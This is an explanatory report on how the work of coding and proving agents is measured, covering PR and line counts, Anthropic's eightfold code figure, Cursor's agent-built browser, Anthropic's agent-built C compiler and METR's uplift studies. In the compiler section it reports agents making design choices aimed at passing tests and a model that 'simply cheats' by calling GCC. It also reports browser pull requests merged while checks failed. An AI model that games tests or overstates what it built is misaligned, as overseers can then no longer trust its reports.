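# Measuring the work of autonomous coding and proving agents on large shared software projects

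## How agents work on a shared codebase and what the records show

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little or no human help. Many coding agents now work in projects shared with people and other agents, and the people who run them usually report the work in counts, such as lines changed, files touched, issues resolved or pull requests merged. A proving agent does similar work in mathematics, writing definitions, theorem statements and proofs that a program checks. Reports of its work often give the number of theorems proved. Most of these figures come from records that software tools keep so that a team can see what changed, who changed it and how to undo it, and it is much less clear how well the figures measure useful work.

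GitHub, the biggest code-hosting platform, described a record year in its annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests (proposed sets of changes) in September 2026. That was more than 40% of the pull requests counted that month, up from 17% in March.

### From issue to release

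A software project keeps its files, and the full history of changes to them, in a shared store called a repository. Work often starts with an issue, an entry in the project's tracker that reports a bug or requests work. GitHub lets anyone open an issue on a public repository, so the number of issues depends partly on how people write up their requests, since a user with three requests may file them as one issue or as three.

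Someone then assigns the issue to an agent. According to GitHub's documentation, its own product, Copilot cloud agent, receives the issue's title, description and existing comments when it is assigned, but does not see comments added later. The agent creates a branch, a parallel version of the repository where it can work without disturbing the main one, and opens a draft pull request linked to the issue, as Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* describes. A pull request is a set of changes submitted for review before it joins the main version of the project.

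VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development* explains that the agent opens a pull request straight away with an empty commit, to set up the place where its changes will go. (A commit is a saved change to one or more files, stored with an identifier, an author and a time.) The project's statistics therefore show one more pull request and one more commit before the agent has written any code. If a user starts the same task from a typed prompt instead, the agent works on a branch by default, and no pull request exists until somebody asks for one.

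Next, the agent works in a temporary environment where, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can explore the code, change it, and run automated tests and linters. Tests run part of the software and compare the result with the expected one, while linters flag bad style and likely mistakes. The agent's steps leave commits and session logs. The number of commits mostly reflects how often the agent saves its work. An agent that saves after every file makes more commits than one that saves once at the end, even if the final code is identical. A session can last at most 59 minutes, and GitHub advises users to break longer tasks into smaller ones. Because each task gets exactly one pull request, this time limit also affects how many pull requests a piece of work produces.

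A diff compares two commits, which are saved versions of the project, and shows the lines added and removed between them. Git, the program underneath GitHub that tracks changes, records an edited line as one deletion and one addition. It can print the number of lines added and deleted in each file and the total number of files modified, but for binary files, such as most images, it prints dashes instead of line counts. Changed lines are lines added plus lines deleted, and net lines are lines added minus lines deleted.

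When the agent finishes, it requests a review. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists the records that a pull request keeps in one place: the conversation, the commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, on which reviewers can comment line by line. A maintainer, who has authority over changes to the project, decides whether to accept or reject the change. Many projects protect their main branch by blocking merges until the required tests pass and the required reviewers approve. The record of a review contains comments, approvals and times, but it does not show how closely the reviewer read the code. Apart from the timestamps, an approval after a two-minute skim looks the same as one after an afternoon's work.

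Merging a pull request means accepting it into the main version. This often closes the related issue too, which affects counts of closed issues. GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue* explains that if the pull request's description contains a keyword such as "fixes" followed by an issue number, merging it into the default branch closes that issue automatically. One description can name several issues. Nothing at this step checks whether the original problem is gone, so an issue can be closed without being fixed. An issue can also stay open after it is fixed if the author of the fix never linked it and nobody closes the issue by hand.

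The last record is the release, a packaged version of the software for other people to download and use. According to GitHub's *About releases*, each release is based on a tag, which marks one point in the repository's history, so readers can work out which merged changes a release contains. GitHub also reports how many times people have downloaded each file in a release. Some projects have no releases, such as a company website where each merged change may be deployed within minutes and no package is ever published.

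*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) links 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents to their commits, file-level diffs, reviews, merge events and related issues. It identifies agents' pull requests by visible signs: a bot's account name, a branch name that starts with "copilot/" or "cursor/", or a line in the text that credits Claude as co-author. This method misses agents that work under a developer's own account and leave no such sign. GitHub's 2026 figures have a similar limit. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company treats detected agent use as a minimum, and that the 40% refers to pull requests with an agent's first draft, not to lines of code. A person may have rewritten most of a draft before the merge, and the pull request would still count toward the 40%.

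### The same process in mathematics

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematics so that a computer can check it. A Lean file consists largely of declarations, which are named definitions, lemmas and theorems, and Lean accepts a theorem only if each step of its proof follows from what came before. Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics in Lean, grows much like a software project. Contributors, some of whom now use proving agents, submit pull requests to a shared repository, automated checks compile the whole library with the proposed change, and maintainers review changes before merging them. Successful compilation serves much the same purpose as passing tests in other projects, but it is far stronger evidence because a proof covers every case rather than the particular ones a test tries. However, Lean lets a file compile with a marked hole where a proof should be,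 and it cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

### Activity, accepted change, delivered function and value

Everyday reports of "output" tend to combine several distinct stages between issue and release. Activity is anything the agent does that leaves a trace, such as commits, lines of code, and opened pull requests. An accepted change is one that a maintainer has merged. Delivered function means that the software people run now does something it should do and did not do before, or has stopped doing something it should not. Value to users is the benefit they get from that function. For example, a correct and well-tested export feature that nobody opens is delivered function with almost no value.

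The records are much better for the early stages. Activity leaves a complete and exact log, and a merge is a definite event with a date. Delivered function is harder to establish because passing tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Download figures are often the only routine record of value, and they show only that files were fetched. Automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, and a person may delete a program the day after installing it.

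GitHub gives organisations that use its agent three measures: pull requests created, pull requests merged and median time to merge. GitHub recommends them for tracking adoption and throughput, and they suit that purpose, but none covers what happens after a change is merged. The Octoverse totals for the year to September 2026 have the same limit. EconoTimes reports 34.3 billion commits and 1.3 billion merged pull requests, and notes that such figures do not assess whether the resulting software is good or useful. At the conference where GitHub released the totals, Jay Parikh, a Microsoft executive vice president, said, "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters," but the totals do not measure completed work in that sense.

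### When a count can stand for something later

Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what people use it to represent, so it depends on the use as well as the number. The count of changed lines may be a reasonable guide to how much text a reviewer has to read but a poor guide to how much the change helps anyone. People who measure agents usually want to know how much useful work the agents do, which becomes clear only towards the end of the process, but most of the available numbers come from the beginning.

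Early counts are still useful because they are easy to collect and available immediately, and two people who apply the same definition get the same answer. Judging value can take months and invites argument. An early count can also substitute well for a measure of value if the share of work that survives each later stage, and the worth of what survives, are about the same across the things compared. For example, if every team gets four in five pull requests merged, and nine in ten of those work, then a team that opens twice as many pull requests delivers about twice as many working changes.

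However, agents are likely to change those shares. Suppose a team opens 100 pull requests a month and merges 80, of which 72 do what they were meant to do. It then brings in agents and opens 300. If it merges 150, and 100 of those work, pull requests opened have tripled, merged pull requests have risen by 88% and working changes by 39%. Someone who knew only the increase in pull requests opened could not calculate the increase in working changes, and even that increase doesn't show whether the average working change matters as much to users as it did before.

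Li and colleagues found, in popular repositories up to June 2025, that maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than those of human developers. They also describe one developer who submitted 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, after submitting 176 without one over the previous three years. Comparing these counts would overstate the gain in output, because agents' pull requests changed the structure of the code less often and each one probably represented less work. Agents have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the size of the acceptance gap in that study is surely out of date, but it is still necessary to check for one.

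Factors other than the agent can also cause a difference in counts. Among repositories created in the Octoverse year, those with a configuration file for an agent averaged eight times as many commits as those without. GitHub describes this only as a correlation, which seems right, because people who set up an agent may simply have more ambitious projects. Some agents also commit at every step, so part of the gap could come from how they save their work.

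The most direct evidence of validity comes from having people who do not know the counts judge how useful each change in a sample was, then checking whether the counts rank the changes in roughly the same order. Such a result holds for the setting it came from but may not hold in others. A link between counts and usefulness that held among human developers in 2015 may fail for agents, which can produce a thousand lines with almost no effort. It may weaken further once someone's pay or an agent's training depends on the count.

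### Three changes to one project

The counts can differ widely. In an invented example, three changes reach the same project in the same week, each as a single merged pull request.

Change A renames a function, a named piece of code that other parts of the program call. The old name appears on 600 lines in 60 files, so the diff shows 600 lines added and 600 deleted. No one had filed an issue for the renaming, and it closes none. Change B fixes a concurrency bug, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. It adds 30 lines and deletes 10 in one file, and closes one issue. Change C adds a feature. It adds 280 lines and deletes 40 across five files, and closes three issues, which a maintainer had split from one user's request.

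| Change | Changed lines | Net lines | Files | Issues closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rename a function | 1,200 (1st) | 0 (3rd) | 60 (1st) | 0 (3rd) |
| B: fix a concurrency bug | 40 (3rd) | 20 (2nd) | 1 (3rd) | 1 (2nd) |
| C: add a feature | 320 (2nd) | 240 (1st) | 5 (2nd) | 3 (1st) |

Ranking the changes by changed lines or files gives the order A, C, B, while ranking them by net lines or issues closed gives C, B, A. Counting merged pull requests ties all three at one each. A has 30 times as many changed lines as B, but an ordinary editing tool could do most of the renaming in A in seconds, while B may have taken days of searching for a fault that appears one time in a thousand. The number of files is also only the crudest measure of spread, which is how widely a change is distributed over a project.

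B doesn't come first in any of these columns, but it could easily be the most useful of the three, depending on facts the table leaves out. B is probably worth more than the new feature if the bug it fixes occasionally corrupts customers' records, but probably not if the bug delays a log message once a year. A changes nothing that a user can see, though a clearer name may save the next developer some confusion. C leads B in the last column only because the maintainer split the request into separate issues. If it had stayed as one issue, B and C would have closed one each, without any change to the code.

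## Lines of code changed

Git treats a file as a list of lines. To produce a diff, it looks for a long sequence of lines that appear in both versions in the same order, then reports every other line as deleted from the old version or added in the new one. Changing one character in a line therefore counts the same as rewriting the whole line. Moving a 50-line function further down a file usually counts as 50 deletions and 50 additions. Comments and blank lines count as much as code.

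Besides changed lines and net lines, a diff gives the deleted share, d, which is the fraction of changed lines that are deletions:

d = deleted / (added + deleted)

A change that only adds lines has d = 0, one that only removes them has d = 1, and one that swaps each old line for a new one has d = 0.5. The table gives these quantities for the renaming, the bug fix, the new feature and one real change. In the real change, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had agents replace Solid with React in its own product (both are libraries for building user interfaces). Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that this took over three weeks and that the result passed the automated checks but still needed careful review.

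| Change | Added | Deleted | Changed | Net | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rename a function | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B: fix a concurrency bug | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 0.25 |
| C: add a feature | 280 | 40 | 320 | 240 | 0.125 |
| Cursor's move to React | 266,000 | 193,000 | 459,000 | 73,000 | 0.42 |

Net lines equal changed lines multiplied by (1 − 2d). Cursor could truthfully describe its migration as 459,000 lines, which is closer to what a reviewer has to read, or as 73,000 lines, which is how much the codebase grew. The deleted share, d, helps distinguish growth from replacement, but it doesn't show whether a replacement was worthwhile. A rewrite that makes a program twice as fast and a mass renaming can both have d = 0.5.

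Plotting additions and deletions separately over time is more informative than any single total. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) does this for a week-long project in which thousands of agents translated a mathematics textbook into Lean. The plot shows a long period of growth, which included material the project did not need, and then a cleanup that began when the researchers changed the agents' instructions.

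### What alters the count

Renaming a function changes every line that mentions it, as in change A. To detect renamed files, Git by default compares deleted files with new ones. It treats a sufficiently similar pair as a rename and counts only the lines that differ. If an analyst turns this detection off, moving a 2,000-line file without editing it counts as 4,000 changed lines, 2,000 deleted and 2,000 added.

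Repositories also hold files that programs write, such as lock files, which list the exact version of every library a project uses. One command that updates a few libraries can change thousands of lines in a lock file. Copying a 50,000-line library into the repository adds 50,000 lines, whereas listing it as a dependency may add one. A tool that changes the indentation of 10,000 lines produces 20,000 changed lines, because Git counts each as one deletion and one addition, even though the program behaves as it did before. Git can ignore changes in spacing, but it doesn't by default.

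Squashing, which combines several commits into one before a merge, removes the intermediate steps from the count. Suppose an agent adds 500 lines in its first commit, then deletes 300 of them and adds 100 others in its second. Summing the commits gives 600 additions and 300 deletions, or 900 changed lines with d = 0.33. After squashing, the same work appears as 300 additions and no deletions, so changed lines fall by two thirds and d falls to zero. Net lines are 300 either way. A team that starts squashing its commits can therefore seem less active and less inclined to delete code, even though its work hasn't changed.

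Line counts are also very uneven, because most changes are small and a few are enormous. Imagine ten merged changes of 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60, 100, 220 and 19,500 lines, the last of which is a copied library. The mean is 2,000 lines, although nine of the ten changes are under 250. The median, the midpoint of the ordered list, is 35. An analyst could instead cap each change at 1,000 lines, which lowers the mean to 150.

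If the team adopts agents and the nine ordinary changes double in size while the library stays the same, the median doubles to 70, the capped mean rises by a third to 200, and the uncapped mean rises by 2.5% to 2,050. Medians and caps keep one unusually large import from dominating the result, but they can also hide growth in large changes. If agents start delivering whole features as single changes of 5,000 lines, a cap of 1,000 counts only a fifth of each, and the median may barely move as long as most changes stay small.

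### Anthropic's eightfold increase

Many of these choices affect the line count in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and uses them to write much of its own software, reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The metric is lines of code merged, divided by the number of engineers multiplied by days. Anthropic does not specify whether it counts added, changed or net lines, whether it excludes generated files and copied libraries, or whether it caps extreme values. "Typical engineer" suggests a median, but elsewhere in the same article Anthropic describes the eightfold rise as an average, measured per quarter against 2021–2025. Anthropic says lines per engineer were constant from 2021 to 2024 and began climbing in 2025, so a baseline that averaged in all of 2025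 would be higher than the 2024 level and would give a multiple below eight. Most likely both statements use the flat period before 2025 as the baseline.

Lines per engineer also needs a definition of "engineer", which the article does not give. If researchers or designers now merge code with Claude's help, and the total includes their lines but the headcount leaves them out, lines per engineer will rise even if the engineers work as before. Nothing in the article suggests that this happened.

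Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity rather than quality. It says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad code. Agents may still use more lines than a person would for the same function, and the line count alone is not enough to work out the productivity gain.

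Its second figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before the company released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. This is the share of all merged lines that Anthropic's tracking can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and because the unattributed lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code as well as code merged to production.

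### Why the share of AI code is a different measure

Claude's share of the lines written can be converted into a multiple of engineers' output only if they still write as many lines themselves as they used to. In that case, a share of 80% means engineers are producing five times as many lines with Claude as they would alone.

When AI writes 80% of an engineer's code, total output may have stayed the same, risen or fallen. For example, an engineer might have merged 100 lines a day before using an agent. If the engineer now writes 20 lines a day and the agent writes 80, output is unchanged. If the engineer still writes 100 and the agent adds 400, output rises to 500. If the engineer writes only 10 and the agent 40, output falls to 50.

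Combining Anthropic's two figures gives a rough check. If each engineer now merges eight times as many lines as in 2024 and Claude writes at least 80% of them, the remaining lines amount to at most 1.6 times the 2024 level, when Claude wrote almost none of the code. Engineers who mainly direct and review agents are unlikely to be typing more code than they did in 2024, so if the true figure is near that limit, much of the remainder is probably generated code and work by Claude that the tracking missed.

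The share of code written by AI also depends heavily on what counts as code. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. A little over seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated, partly from private discussions with employees, that the share of merged lines was more like 50% across the company and around 90% on a minority of teams. The share was probably closer to 90% if all code that was at all useful counted, including scripts run only once. Anthropic's own figure for merged code has since passed 80%.

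Redwood Research also guessed that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, since AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. This could be true of merged code without the sharp drop in quality that one reader argued it would require, because sound code can still add little. For example, an engineer might merge a polished web page for viewing experiment results that the team would otherwise have managed without.

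Code can be sound and still add little. For example, an engineer might merge a polished web page for viewing experiment results when the team would have managed without one.

### Cursor's web browser

Early in 2026, two groups of agents built large programs with little human help, and their makers announced each program's size in lines of code. The first program was FastRender, a web browser from Cursor. Lin, the engineer behind it, reported on 14 January that hundreds of agents had worked for nearly a week and written over a million lines across 1,000 files. Some agents planned tasks, others carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

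Other accounts gave different sizes for the browser. According to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put it at three million lines. Fortune (2026) wrote of agents coordinating across "millions of lines of code". The programmer Simon Willison gave a figure of about 1.6 million lines of Rust, the language the browser is written in. These figures may not contradict each other, because the project was still growing and a total for the whole repository can include copied libraries and other files that a count of the browser's own code would leave out.

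Two days after the announcement, a blogger tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also reports that the blogger found no commit among the latest 100 that compiled cleanly, and that recent pull requests had been merged while their automated checks were failing.

Other critics focused on borrowed code. Truell had said that the rendering engine, which turns a web page into an image, was written from scratch and had its own JavaScript engine. On the forum Hacker News, nindalf pointed out that FastRender's dependencies included html5ever and cssparser, from the existing browser engine Servo, and rquickjs, which gives Rust programs access to an existing JavaScript engine. Another commenter replied that FastRender used Servo's code only for narrow jobs, such as splitting HTML into tokens and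 matching style rules, and that the agents had written most of the page layout code themselves.

Lin, posting as wilsonzlin on the same forum, replied that he had merged a newer version that fixed the build. He wrote that the experimental system could leave the repository incomplete for a while but did converge. In a fuller account to Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, he said that the agents had chosen almost all the libraries and that his instructions had never specified which parts to write themselves. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, as a stopgap because other agents were still writing the project's own. Agents also copied Taffy, a layout library, into the repository and edited it there. Lin said he had deliberately accepted small, temporary errors because making every commit compile would have held up the other agents. He also said that Cursor never meant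 the browser for production use.

The repository had build instructions by 19 January. Willison (2026), whose post is also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them and got a working browser window. Google's home page and his own blog were legible and mostly correct, with obvious glitches such as a huge plus sign near the search button. A few days later Lin showed him GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN loading slowly but usably with JavaScript switched off.

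The complaint that the browser did not compile was therefore fair on 16 January and out of date three days later. The line count was still a poor measure of how much the browser could do. The engineer Oliver Medhurst, quoted in Briefly, said that Servo and another browser project, Ladybird, do more in about a million lines each. The blogger who had reported the failed build then made a rival with a single agent in three days. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, describes it as a solid basic renderer in 20,000 lines of Rust. It used no outside Rust libraries, but relied on the operating system to draw text and images. FastRender was about 80 times as long but attempted much more, including a JavaScript engine, so the ratio doesn't measure waste. Even so, somebody who saw only the two line counts would badly misjudge how much the programs differed in what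 they could display.

### Anthropic's C compiler

The second showcase was a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote it in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. It came to 100,000 lines of Rust, a tenth of the size Lin claimed for the browser. Much more evidence that it worked came from Carlini, who reports that it could build a bootable version of Linux for three families of processor, compile the database SQLite and the game Doom, and pass 99% of most compiler test suites.

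He also listed the limitations of the agents' compiler. It used GCC, the long-established C compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors because its own output was too big to fit. The demonstration video also relied on GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Even with all optimisations on, the agents' compiler produced slower code than GCC with all optimisations off.

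*CCC vs GCC* (2026), an outside test of the agents' compiler, found that it compiled all 2,844 C files in a standard configuration of the Linux kernel without an error. The build then failed at linking with about 40,000 errors, which the tester traced to faulty records that the compiler had written for certain kernel data structures. Carlini had reported a kernel that booted, but he had also said that Claude would keep changing the code after publication, so the two builds may have used different versions or settings.

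The same tester compiled SQLite with the compiler and got correct answers to every query, but a benchmark that took 10 seconds with unoptimised GCC took over two hours, 737 times as long. One of the 42 queries took almost all of that time. Simple operations were only 1 to 7 times slower, so the 737-fold ratio is a poor summary for the same reason that a mean is a poor summary of lines per change. The "hello world" example in the project's instructions also failed on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, because the compiler did not look in the right folders for standard files.

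Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, read the source code and its history for *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He calls the project real progress and compares it to a competent textbook implementation, but he found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests rather than handling C programs in general. He also mentions complaints that parts of the compiler closely resemble existing code, although the agents had no internet access while they worked. Lattner, who learned from earlier compilers himself, thinks it ridiculous to criticise this one for doing the same, but he accepts that the line between learning and copying raises unsettled legal questions.

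Carlini had conceded most of the technical limits before anyone else tested the compiler, writing that Claude "simply cheats" by calling GCC for the early boot stage. He presented the project as a test of what models could just barely do and said it was not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler. Gloeckle and colleagues cite the complaints about both showcases as a reason to test agents on work they cannot copy. They chose a textbook that Lean's main library mostly does not cover.

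### Old objections to counting lines

Programmers were arguing about line counts decades before coding agents existed. In the 1970s Capers Jones, a researcher at IBM, pointed out that line counts penalise more expressive programming languages. If a task takes 1,000 lines in a low-level language and 200 in a high-level one, a programmer who uses the high-level language and finishes in half the time writes 60% fewer lines per day, and so appears less productive. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, argued in 1988 that people should think of lines as spent rather than produced, since somebody has to read and maintain each one. In a well-known story from 1982, Apple managers asked the Lisa computer's software team to report how many lines they wrote each week, and Bill Atkinson entered −2,000 after making part of the graphics code simpler and much faster.

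These objections apply with more force to agents, since the effort of typing no longer limits how much unnecessary code a project takes on.

### Why the counts are still worth keeping

Line counts are easy to collect, and they can be computed from a project's first commit onward. An analyst who decides today to exclude generated files can apply the same rule to code from 2021, as long as the history is intact. Surveys don't allow this, because if engineers weren't asked in 2021 how productive they felt that week, their answers can't be collected now.

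Line counts are most informative about large changes within one organisation. A new formatting tool or a single copied library could easily explain a 10% rise in one quarter. Anthropic's figures are much harder to explain that way, since lines per engineer stayed flat for four years, started to climb when Claude began running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster once models could work on their own for longer. This timing makes it very likely that AI caused most of the increase in lines. Redwood Research, which doubts the 90% claim, also thinks merged lines written by AI may be worth tracking, because they have some predictive value and are easier to measure than the total speed-up.

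A line count is much easier to interpret if its publisher reports additions and deletions separately, says which files were left out, gives a median alongside the mean, and states any cap. Keeping the same rules every year also helps, even if they are imperfect, because a consistent error mostly cancels out in a comparison of 2026 with 2024.

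## From code volume to estimates of productivity and effort

Even a carefully defined line count does not measure how much more work people get done. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises what a person or group accomplishes in a given time. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to calculate the uplift implied by the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. He concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what a researcher there achieves. This is his own view, and others at METR disagree.

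### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and communicating. M is the factor by which code output has grown, here 8. It is a mean because Anthropic's graph divides all the code by the number of active contributors, people who have written code in the past twelve months. β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asks consider reasonable.

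He combines the two kinds of work with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, where Y is the value of the research:

Y = code^β × other^(1 − β)

Suppose AI multiplies code output by M and leaves the other work as it was. The new value is (M × code)^β × other^(1 − β). Dividing this by the old value cancels everything except M^β, so the uplift, U, is

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. The result depends heavily on β. U is 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa says he is very unsure of β and fixes it only for simplicity. His assumption that AI does nothing for the other work is conservative, since U would rise to 3.22 if AI also made that work 1.3 times as productive.

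### How well code can replace other work

Extra code is worth more if it can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At a low elasticity, code and other work are like left and right shoes, in Kwa's comparison, and more of one is little use without more of the other. At a high elasticity, one can easily replace the other, like butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas assumes an elasticity of 1, but nobody knows the value for AI research, so Kwa repeated the calculation with a formula that allows any value.

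The general version adds one more quantity, g, the factor by which AI raises the code a researcher produces per hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done, then

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Since M is known, each elasticity allows only one value of g and one of U.

| Elasticity (σ) | Code per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
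|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers who can code faster move most of their time to other work, which now limits their progress. They can still produce eight times the code only if AI has made coding enormously faster, and the time this frees is worth a lot. At an elasticity of 2, they spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same growth in code. The differences in speed-up and in time spent coding nearly cancel, so U stays close to 2.8.

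This stability is partly luck, because Anthropic's figure for M happens to be close to e², or about 7.4, and Kwa shows that the elasticity matters least near that value. With M = 30, the same equations give an uplift of about 3.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5 at an elasticity of 2. So if code output keeps rising, it will become a less precise guide to uplift, even if the code is as good as before.

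Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine, low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. More of the extra lines are then less valuable, so the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

### Longer code, marginal code and badly spent time

All these results assume that a line merged in 2026 is worth as much as a similar line from before 2025. The best experimental evidence on this comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers described the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Ten developers completed tasks of both kinds, and their pull requests added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Some of the extra lines may have been additional tests or documentation rather than a longer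 way of doing the same thing.

If Anthropic's AI-assisted code is also 1.83 times as long for the same function, useful output has grown by a factor of 8 / 1.83, or about 4.4, and U falls from 2.83 to 2.09. In the version with low-stakes and high-stakes code, U falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Using the ends of the trial's confidence interval in the simple formula gives U values of 2.56 and 1.76.

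Kwa doubts that length explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. He has heard that the newer models don't write much wordier code than the ones they replaced, so padding probably doesn't explain most of the later rise.

That reply doesn't cover concise code that is barely useful, and people may write more of it as agents improve. Kwa has seen plenty at METR, including a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check and a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. He argues that such code must be worth something. If a sensible person decides to do a job only once an agent makes it 25 times faster, each hour the job would have taken unaided should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as an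 hour spent on the code that person would otherwise have written by hand.

His colleague Nate Rush gives these discounts more weight. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and half of it might have very little value, which would leave about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. With β = 0.5, any combined discount of more than two brings U below 2, and the trial's estimate for length alone is 1.83. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is reasonable, but the public figures are too weak to rule out Rush's lower one. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how long its AI-written code is for a given function and how much of it people use.

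The model also assumes that researchers put their time where it helps research most. They may instead write code because it has become fun or because their employer encourages it. People can also be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In the 2025 trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Kwa attributes part of that gap to inexperience with the tools, which is no longer a problem for Anthropic's staff.

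### What METR's second trial changed

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and METR no longer treats it as a guide to current ones. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

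METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

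Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's own judgement. Respondents to a survey published in May 2026 estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial. According to Kwa, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier Anthropic survey, cited in the company's February 2026 risk report, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because calibrated answers are known to be hard to get.

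### Uplift on old tasks, in value and on new tasks

These numbers disagree partly because they measure different things. METR distinguishes old tasks, which a person would do in a typical day without AI, from new tasks, which the same person chooses once AI is available. Its example is an engineer who works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour.

Without AI, the engineer produces four documents and four pull requests a day. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. If the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, a day now yields four documents and eight pull requests. In METR's example, the value of a day is the square root of the product of the two counts, so it rises from 4 to 5.66.

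| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | Hours for the old tasks without AI and with it | 8 / 6 = 1.33 |
| Uplift in value | Value of a day with AI and without it | 5.66 / 4 = 1.41 |
| Uplift on new tasks | Hours for the new tasks without AI and with it | 12 / 8 = 1.50 |

The order in the table holds more generally:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

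The reasoning is short if doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much. With AI, the engineer could finish the old day's work in six hours, and so could do 1.33 times as much of everything in eight. The engineer would choose a different mix of work only if it were worth at least that much, so value must have risen by at least a factor of 1.33. Without AI, the new day's work would take 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two thirds of it in eight. The engineer chose the old mix instead, so it must have been worth at least two thirds as much as the new one, which means value rose by at most a factor of 1.5. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the general case, which matches an old result about measuring the cost of living.

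The limits move apart as AI's help becomes more uneven across tasks. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the three figures become 1.67, 2.24 and 3. In the worst case, people use AI for large jobs they would never have done by hand, which METR calls Cadillac tasks. *Formal Uplift* gives the example of one of its two authors, who started building personal apps once Claude Code could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app might have taken him months before, but he had built almost none, which suggests they weren't worth much to him. If a day contains enough work like this, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any amount.

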